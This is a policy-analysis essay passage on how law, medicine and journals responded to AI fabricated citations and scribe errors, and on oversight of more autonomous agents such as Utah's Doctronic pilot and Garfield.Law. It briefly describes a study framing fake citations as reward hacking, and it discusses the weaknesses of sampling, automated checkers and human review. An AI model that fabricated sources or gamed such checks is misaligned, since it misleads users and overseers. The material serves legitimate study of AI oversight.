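The table also makes a field look faster than it was if one member acted quickly. Among journals, though, the typical member was quick too. *Policies on artificial intelligence chatbots among academic publishers* cites a count by Lund and Naheem, who found AI policies at 176 of 300 leading journals in late spring 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. By late 2024, 135 of 168 general medical journals had guidance or endorsed someone else's, according to *Editors' role in shaping the publishing environment*. Higher-ranked journals were more likely to have it. By contrast, the first of the 13 federal appeals courts to adopt a special rule, the Tenth Circuit, took four years.

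As far as anyone can tell, behaviour changes last. In law, the number of decisions about hallucinated material peaked in the first quarter of 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, and changes in lawyers' habits may not explain much of the fall since then. In journals, the share of papers with a fabricated reference was still rising early in 2026, three years after the rules. AI-assisted writing had grown about as fast at journals with a policy as at those without one. For clinical notes, there are no figures over time. Some of the apparent delay must come from the difficulty of measuring habits, but the journal figures are hard to explain that way.

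### Email and surgical checklists

Lawyers waited longer for advice about email. The ABA's ethics committee approved unencrypted email for confidential client messages in March 1999, roughly four years after the internet opened fully to commercial traffic, compared with 20 months for language models. The starting date is approximate, since a few lawyers used email before 1995 and many began well after it. In 2017 the committee qualified its advice, warning that some sensitive messages need stronger protection. The committee drew on its older technology opinions when writing Opinion 512, according to Technology Law's *ABA Issues Comprehensive Formal Ethics Opinion on Lawyers' Use of Generative AI*.

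Surgical checklists are a better guide to the gap between a rule and a habit, because researchers measured what happened after hospitals adopted them. The World Health Organization launched its checklist in June 2008, and about two years later, in July 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 of those hospitals in 2014. The hospitals reported very high compliance, but deaths after surgery fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, so the reported compliance was poor evidence that operations had become safer. The checklist may do less good than earlier research had suggested, or staff may have ticked the boxes and worked as before.

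### Why law punished first

In court, the opposing side gains from finding a mistake in a filing. Avianca's lawyers questioned the cases in *Mata* two weeks after receiving the brief, and Castel imposed the penalty 99 days later. Clinical notes have no such opponent checking them. Doctors Manitoba's *AI scribe reminder* describes scribe errors that a physician happened to find while reviewing records, including a symptom the patient had denied having. The clinician who signs the note is supposed to catch such errors, but in *An Evaluation of AI-Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, a study of clinicians' online discussions, one commenter wrote that proofreading is "disincentivized in any model which rewards productivity".

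Public records let outsiders help find fabricated citations and let everyone see the results. Damien Charlotin could build his database only because judges publish their decisions, which usually name the lawyers. Medical researchers have been more discreet. Topaz and colleagues withheld the source passages and full outputs from their test of 26 models because releasing them could identify published papers that contain fabricated references. But publicity alone cannot be enough, because journal articles are public too, and publishers had acted on fewer than 2% of the papers in which Topaz's audit found fabricated references.

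One possible explanation for the difference in timing is how easily citations can be checked in each field, which a preregistered experiment allows us to compare. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about US federal case law, medicine and other academic subjects to 12 openly available models, using four versions of the prompt. Of the 43,200 answers, 25,530 contained citations. Software looked up the citations in open databases, and an AI judge with web search then examined those that the databases had not confirmed. In 3.90% of the legal answers with citations, none of the citations could be confirmed as real or found to be fake. The same was true of 0.10% of the medical answers with citations and 0.03% of the other academic ones.

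The gap was far wider in an earlier pilot that used only databases, without web search. Between 64% and 91% of its legal answers were unsettled, depending on the prompt.

These figures have weaknesses. Only Naboulsi labelled the citations used to test the judge, and about a fifth of the citations the judge marked as fabricated were real. The judge also had no access to CourtListener, so it may have checked some legal citations by case name but not by volume and page. Paywalls sometimes stopped it from confirming medical papers. But none of this seems likely to reverse a 39-fold difference.

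Fabricated citations were punished first in law, even though medical references are easier to check with free tools, so ease of checking can't explain the order. Liu and colleagues point out that to check a citation, a self-represented litigant faces per-page fees on the official federal system and charges of up to $100 a search from commercial providers. The difficulty of checking clinical notes does help to explain why errors in them so rarely come to light.

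A judge can also punish a lawyer directly. Castel imposed his penalty 113 days after the brief was filed. Colorado's disciplinary system, which was quick by the standards of licensing bodies, suspended Zachariah Crabill 202 days after his filing. Other licensing bodies have taken longer to reach such cases. Mach (2026) reported in *'Out of character'* that a Canadian law society tribunal gave its reasons in July 2026 for a six-month suspension of a lawyer who had lied about using ChatGPT.

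Medical regulators have barely begun to handle complaints about AI. The General Medical Council (GMC) received eight about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026, according to HSJ (2026), a British health service journal. The GMC closed six of the first eight at the initial assessment and investigated two, one of which was still open in July. The Nursing and Midwifery Council had received five. *GMC publishes fitness to practise data for doctors* reports that the GMC assessed 13,465 concerns of all kinds in 2025 and closed about 90% of them without a full investigation, so its handling of the AI complaints does not show leniency towards AI. Only about one in 1,700 of the 2025 concerns involved AI.

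The last explanation, that harm is easier to trace to one act in law than in medicine, accounts for the lack of negligence judgments in medicine much better than the lack of discipline. According to WJLTA's *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, an injured patient has to prove, among other things, that a failure in the record caused the injury. That is difficult when several people have treated the patient. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* also argues that existing ways of assigning liability work poorly when a clinician acts on a plausible but wrong answer from a model. But neither a judge applying Rule 11 nor a medical board needs to find any harm.

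### Whether so few cases can separate the causes

With so few cases, it is hard to choose among the five explanations. Lawyers' filings and clinical notes differ in nearly every respect, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Judges' rulings and journal references are more useful comparisons, because each shares most of its features with lawyers' filings.

| | Lawyers' filings | Judges' rulings | Journal references | AI scribe notes |
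|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent looking for errors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Public record | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Easy to check | Yes, with a database | Yes, with a database | Yes | Rarely |
| Someone who can punish at once | Yes | No | Editor, but only the paper | No |
| Breach complete without injury | Yes | Unclear | Yes | For discipline, not for negligence |
| What happened | Penalty within 7 months | Lawyers reported errors within weeks; no known public discipline | Rules within 9 weeks; little enforcement | No known sanction |

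The parties' lawyers found the errors in Judge Neals's ruling within 22 days and those in Judge Wingate's within two, but no one could readily punish a federal judge. Journal references were public and easy to check, and an editor could reject or retract the paper, but no one had much to gain from checking. These comparisons suggest that law was quick because it had both opponents to find errors and a body with immediate power to punish them.

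That is a plausible reading of four cases, but other readings fit them as well. Castel could apply a rule written decades before ChatGPT, which would have sped things up whoever found the errors. The wide publicity around *Mata* may also have taught other lawyers and judges what to look for. England doesn't fit the argument well either. Its lawyers have opponents and its judges can make costs orders at once, yet the barrister who tracks British cases knew of only two or three in February 2025. This exception may be less serious than it looks, because Britain has fewer lawyers than the United States and its court files are harder for outsiders to read, but each of these explanations adds another possible cause.

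Better evidence would come from comparing hospitals that audit signed notes with otherwise similar hospitals that do not. If clinicians changed their habits only at the audited hospitals, the most likely reason for medicine's delay would be that nobody was checking. If clinicians did not change their habits even when audited, weak penalties would be a better explanation.

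## What the record implies for systems that act with less supervision

In most of the cases so far, a person could have read the model's text before filing, signing or sending it. An AI agent carries out several steps towards a goal without anyone approving each one, so a person may never get that chance. Regulators in Utah and England have each let a company use AI for most of a professional's task, and both set terms before the service opened, whereas lawyers and doctors began using chatbots before there were rules for them.

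### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, an American company, runs a chatbot that answers health questions and sells video visits with doctors. State and federal laws technically do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. A 2024 state law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily suspend particular rules for a company, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox.

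The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026. The system may renew a licensed clinician's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The roughly 190 permitted drugs range from vitamin D to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause dangerous bleeding if a drug interaction is missed.

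A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks the details against a prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. It sends the renewal to the pharmacy if the answers fit the guidelines and otherwise passes the case to a doctor. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can ask a doctor to review it.

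Under the agreement, human review shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah checks every renewal before it goes out. For the next 1,000, doctors check every renewal afterwards. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Published accounts differ. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and the agreement lists nine classes. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the second phase as a 10% sample rather than a check of every renewal. The state can amend the plan in writing, so one of these accounts may describe a later version.

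Doctronic is responsible for running and monitoring the system, and patients who are harmed can still sue. The state's licensing division agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello said it was unclear whether the company would bear the responsibility that normally falls on the doctor who signs. No court has had to decide the question. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI.

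Doctronic's best-known figure, which Deseret News (2026) repeated, is that its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. The figure comes from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, not renewals, and the system's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of them.

Results from the pilot's first five months are more relevant. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the reviewer wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. The second doctor apparently did not re-examine renewals that the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it was too cautious in 31% of cases. All these doctors were Doctronic's own, though the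 state has begun an independent review.

About three months into the pilot, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the state knew of no serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase. Nobody had yet tested how safe the system is when a renewal reaches the pharmacy before a doctor sees it.

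In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Officials refused the next day. They replied that a doctor still reviewed every renewal and that the board's role was advisory (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

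In *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, Bruce (2026) reported on 9 October that the state's experiment also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. Doctronic's 12-month term was due to end about two weeks later, unless the state granted the one extension that the agreement allows.

### Small debts in England

Garfield.Law helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised it as a law firm in May 2025. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, authorisation took eight months. A user uploads the unpaid invoice, and the system checks whether the claim is within the legal time limit and whether the debtor is solvent. It then drafts a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the debtor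 still doesn't pay, the system can prepare the claim and the papers for trial.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* lists the regulator's conditions. The system cannot propose case law, which removes the main opportunity to invent it, and it takes no step without the client's approval. A plumber chasing an invoice can confirm the facts in a letter but probably can't judge the law, so the client's approval is only a partial check. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. Philip Young, the firm's litigator co-founder, read all the documents himself at first. He planned to check only a sample, chosen by risk, once he was confident in the results.

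Garfield, an AI-powered law firm, says its users have started more than 600 claims and recovered or resolved over £500,000 in just over a year, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. In its first trial, which Computer Weekly dated to 14 May 2026, a freelance consultant won £7,000 with papers Garfield had prepared, although a human barrister argued the case. The firm's figures do not include an error rate, and the Law Society Gazette noted that the court has not published its judgment. Garfield also wrote four witness statements for the trial. The Civil Justice Council later proposed a declaration for witnesses that could rule out this practice if it applied to small claims.

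### Guidance on agents in 2026

Most professional bodies that addressed agents in 2026 applied existing professional duties to them and asked for more caution. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced the 2023 version and covers agents at the state supreme court's request. Under the guidance, lawyers must review and approve all outputs, decisions, advice and filings. They may not let an agent file documents or communicate with a court on its own, or send out client information without safeguards and human review. Systems with more autonomy need more oversight.

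Oregon's bar treated a lawyer who uses an AI agent to handle inquiries from new clients as supervising the company that supplies the agent, not the agent itself, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). This seems more realistic than Florida's 2024 comparison of AI to a paralegal, because a lawyer can't discipline software but can question its supplier and cancel the contract. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use*, which also covers agents, took the familiar position that AI creates no new duties, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

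*Treat Agentic AI With 'Absolute Caution,' BSB Guidance Warns* (Taddia, 2026) reports that the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England, told them to treat AI agents as high risk and approach them with "absolute caution". The Solicitors Regulation Authority extended its guidance on supervision to AI in June, according to New Law Journal. Two months later it issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), which it will take into account when it exercises its powers, so solicitors have more reason to follow the notice than ordinary advice.

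Doctors' representatives were more hostile to autonomy. The American Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* reports that AMA delegates resolved in June that AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* lists the conditions, which include use at the direction of the treating physician and auditable safety data. Doctronic's later phases would not meet the first of these, because the patient's own doctor plays no part in the renewal. The AMA has an interest in keeping this work for physicians, but it cannot stop the pilot.

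### How far agents are in use

Lawyers seem to have received guidance on agents before most of them used any. In a 2026 survey by Thomson Reuters, which sells agents, 15% of more than 1,500 professional organisations already used them and nearly a third had no plans to, according to Furman in *Law Firms and Legal Departments Dip Toes Into Agentic AI*. Warren (2026), in *Agentic AI following GenAI’s growth trajectory in legal*, reports that under 20% of law firms used agents and half were planning or considering it.

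Bajina's *Is the legal profession ready for agentic AI?* reports that the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, had found no evidence of agents in legal practice as recently as April 2026. The two findings may be compatible, because a firm answering a survey might count any product that performs several steps in a row, while the Law Society's *The future of agentic AI in legal practice* describes agents as systems that set goals, plan and act without needing human instruction. Garfield would meet only the broader definition.

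There is less evidence from medicine. Utah's pilots are the clearest examples of AI doing clinical work that it is eventually meant to do alone, and in the summer of 2026 a doctor was still approving each of Doctronic's prescription renewals.

### The argument from delay

The slow response to chatbots is the basis of an argument for expecting trouble with agents:

1. Working norms for text that a model drafts and a person signs took years to form.
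2. More autonomous systems will spread at least as fast as drafting tools did.
3. Their errors will be harder to see.
4. Professionals will therefore use these systems for a period without working norms.

Professional habits were still unsettled four years after ChatGPT's release, although the first penalty came within seven months. Regulators were able to fix the limits, checks and responsibility for Doctronic and Garfield before the first patient or client arrived because both companies needed permission. Utah's law did not let software authorise a prescription renewal, and Garfield could not operate as a regulated law firm without a licence. A doctor or solicitor who already has a licence can usually start using an agent in their own work without asking a regulator. The medical board's letter also showed that terms a state agrees with one company are not yet a norm that doctors expect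 each other to follow.

The claim about speed is uncertain. About 15% of organisations used agents in early 2026, and 11% of American lawyers used AI of any kind in 2023. These starting points look similar, although one figure counts organisations and the other counts people. Agents may then spread more slowly than chatbots did, because a doctor can open a chatbot on a phone without telling the hospital, but an agent that orders tests or updates records needs access that only the hospital can grant. But suppliers are adding agents to software that firms already use, so some firms will acquire them through an update without deciding to.

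An agent's mistakes can be hard to see when it delivers its work, but they may be easier to reconstruct later than a person's if the agent logs its steps and somebody reads the log. Suppose an agent reads 5,000 documents and picks 50 for a lawyer, leaving out the one that decides the case. The selection looks competent, and nothing in it shows the lawyer that a document is missing. An in-house lawyer quoted by Warren worried about "many unknowns that are hidden beneath the process". But software can record every step. Doctronic undertook to log each decision its system makes, while a doctor who renews a prescription out of habit leaves no record of why. Labelling the system's renewals for pharmacists also gives an outsider a chance to object, which clinical notes do not.

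The conclusion holds best for agents that licensed professionals adopt on their own authority, and mostly fails for systems that first need a regulator's permission. It also leaves out the protection that existing duties provide from the first day of use. If an agent cites an invented case in a court filing, a judge can penalise the lawyer under the same rule that Judge Castel applied in *Mata*.

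### The limits of a signature

Almost every norm described so far, for court filings and clinical notes alike, relies on a person who signs or approves the work. That person can be held responsible for it, which is supposed to make them check it first. If a system produces enough output, the person who signs can no longer check it all, even though they are still responsible for it.

Suppose an agent produces 100 outputs a day, two of them faulty, and checking each one carefully takes five minutes. Checking them all takes 500 minutes.

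| Share of outputs checked | Reviewer's time per day | Faulty outputs that nobody checks, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8 hours 20 minutes | 0 |
| 10% | 50 minutes | 1.8 |
| 5% | 25 minutes | 1.9 |

Fully reviewing 100 outputs a day would take more than a normal working day, leaving no time for clients or patients. At one minute each, the review would take 1 hour and 40 minutes, but doctors already leave errors in drafts when they have more than a minute to read each one. A reviewer who gets through all 100 will probably miss some faults too.

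California's instruction to review all outputs means a lawyer can use only as many agents as they can check. That is sensible for court filings, since few lawyers file 100 documents a day. It is much less realistic for an agent that sorts email or selects documents, because lawyers may well approve its choices without checking them. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) argued that once AI can act, lawyers must control what it is allowed to do as well as check what it wrote.

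Utah protected the named prescriber from discipline and made the company responsible, which is reasonable because the doctor never saw the case. The English regulator instead kept named solicitors responsible for every output, including any that Young's sampling would miss. This gives the solicitors a strong reason to build good controls, since they could lose their licences. It is also fair to Young, who can change the system or switch it off.

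Blaming an employed doctor who has no say over the software would be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they barely control. Responsibility does the most good when it falls on whoever can change the system, often a hospital, a firm or a supplier. A weakness of Utah's arrangement is that a company has no medical licence to lose, so its incentive to be careful depends on lawsuits that courts have not yet heard and on the state's willingness to end the pilot.

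### Slow institutions or fast capabilities

How much this matters depends partly on how quickly agents improve and spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that better AI methods take a long time to change how people work, because companies have to turn the methods into products and organisations then have to reorganise around them. Factories needed decades to get much benefit from electricity because their owners had to redesign them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. If they are right, institutions will have time to adapt, and the delay described above will be partly harmless because use will be delayed too.

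Utah's pilot and the restrictions on Garfield fit this view. The spread of chatbots among doctors, at Mount Sinai for example, fits it less well. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that wide use can be shallow. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Doctors who ask a chatbot one question a day have not reorganised their work around it, although one wrong answer can still hurt a patient.

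The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects capabilities to change much faster. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Florida's filing rule came 42 months after ChatGPT's release. If a rule on agents took as long from December 2026, it would arrive in June 2030, perhaps more than two years after the systems it was meant for had become obsolete.

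If that forecast is right, it would also weaken a basic assumption behind human review, that the reviewer knows better than the machine. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, many AI systems working alone already wrote better plans than doctors with access to one. A doctor who overrules such a system may do more harm than one who defers to it, and requiring human approval of every step could make care worse.

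The forecasts and Narayanan and Kapoor could both be right, because the forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with what people will let it do. A system that diagnosed better than any doctor in 2028 would still need legal permission to prescribe. The record supports Narayanan and Kapoor on formal permission, which has been slow and narrow, but it supports the expectation of rapid change where individuals can start using a tool on their own. Fast progress would also increase this individual use, because people would be more tempted to use a very capable system before anyone had approved it.

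Rule-makers can prepare for either outcome by regulating results instead of naming a technology. In Florida, anyone who signs a filing represents that the authorities it cites exist, and that wording would apply unchanged to a brief that an AI agent researched, wrote and formatted. A rule that relies on a 2023 definition of generative AI may become outdated sooner.

### Licences, samples, reports and automated checks

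Licensing in stages is the remedy with the most direct precedent. The evidence for it is still limited, partly because small trials can't rule out rare harms. If none of the first 250 patients is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,250 patients without harm, it could be as high as 0.24%. If 100,000 people then used the service, up to 240 might be harmed, so the state would need to keep monitoring it long after the early phases had gone well. Licensing is also slow. Eight months is reasonable for one firm, but a regulator could not give every new agent the same attention.

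Auditing a sample takes far less time than reviewing everything, and it works well for finding common faults. In the example above, a reviewer who checked ten outputs a day for four working weeks would see 200. If 2% of outputs were faulty, the sample would have a 98% chance of containing at least one fault. If only one in 1,000 were faulty, the chance would be 18%. Sampling by risk, as Young planned for Garfield, should improve on this. A Utah auditor would learn more from checking renewals of blood thinners than from checking the same number of vitamin D renewals. The auditors should also be independent, unlike the doctors who produced Doctronic's first results.

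Neither a random nor a risk-based sample will stop most individual errors, because the unsampled renewals have already gone out. Incident reports can reveal some of those errors. The solicitors' regulator received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society Gazette. The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) proposes guidance on when lawyers must report an opponent who files unchecked AI output. Those reports would come from opposing lawyers, who have no equivalent in medicine.

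Doctronic must tell the state about any complaint or harm it learns of, but it may never learn that a patient bled after a wrong prescription renewal if the patient went to an emergency department unfamiliar with the company. The absence of serious reports after three months was therefore weak evidence of safety. Fear of punishment also discourages people from reporting their own mistakes. American pilots can report theirs confidentially to NASA and gain some protection from penalties, and a similar scheme for clinicians and lawyers would probably bring in more reports about agents.

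Automated checking is the only one of these remedies that can keep up with 100 to 100,000 outputs a day. Doctronic planned to have a language model review every conversation. The best evidence on such checkers comes from legal citations, where the agents described earlier were much better at spotting fake cases than real cases that had been misrepresented. A checker may also miss the same errors as the system it checks, particularly if both run on the same model. Checkers are better suited to choosing which outputs a person should read than to replacing that person.

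Both regulators also used a simpler safeguard by removing the most dangerous functions. Garfield's system can't propose case law, and Doctronic's has hard stops against dispensing controlled drugs. These limits don't depend on a reviewer's attention, so they work as well on the ten-thousandth case as on the first. But they make the system less useful, and they help only with dangers that somebody foresaw. Courts could do something similar for general-purpose agents. California tells lawyers not to let an agent file documents by itself. An electronic filing system could enforce this by requiring the lawyer to confirm each submission on a separate device that the agent can't control, though the lawyer could still approve the document without reading it.
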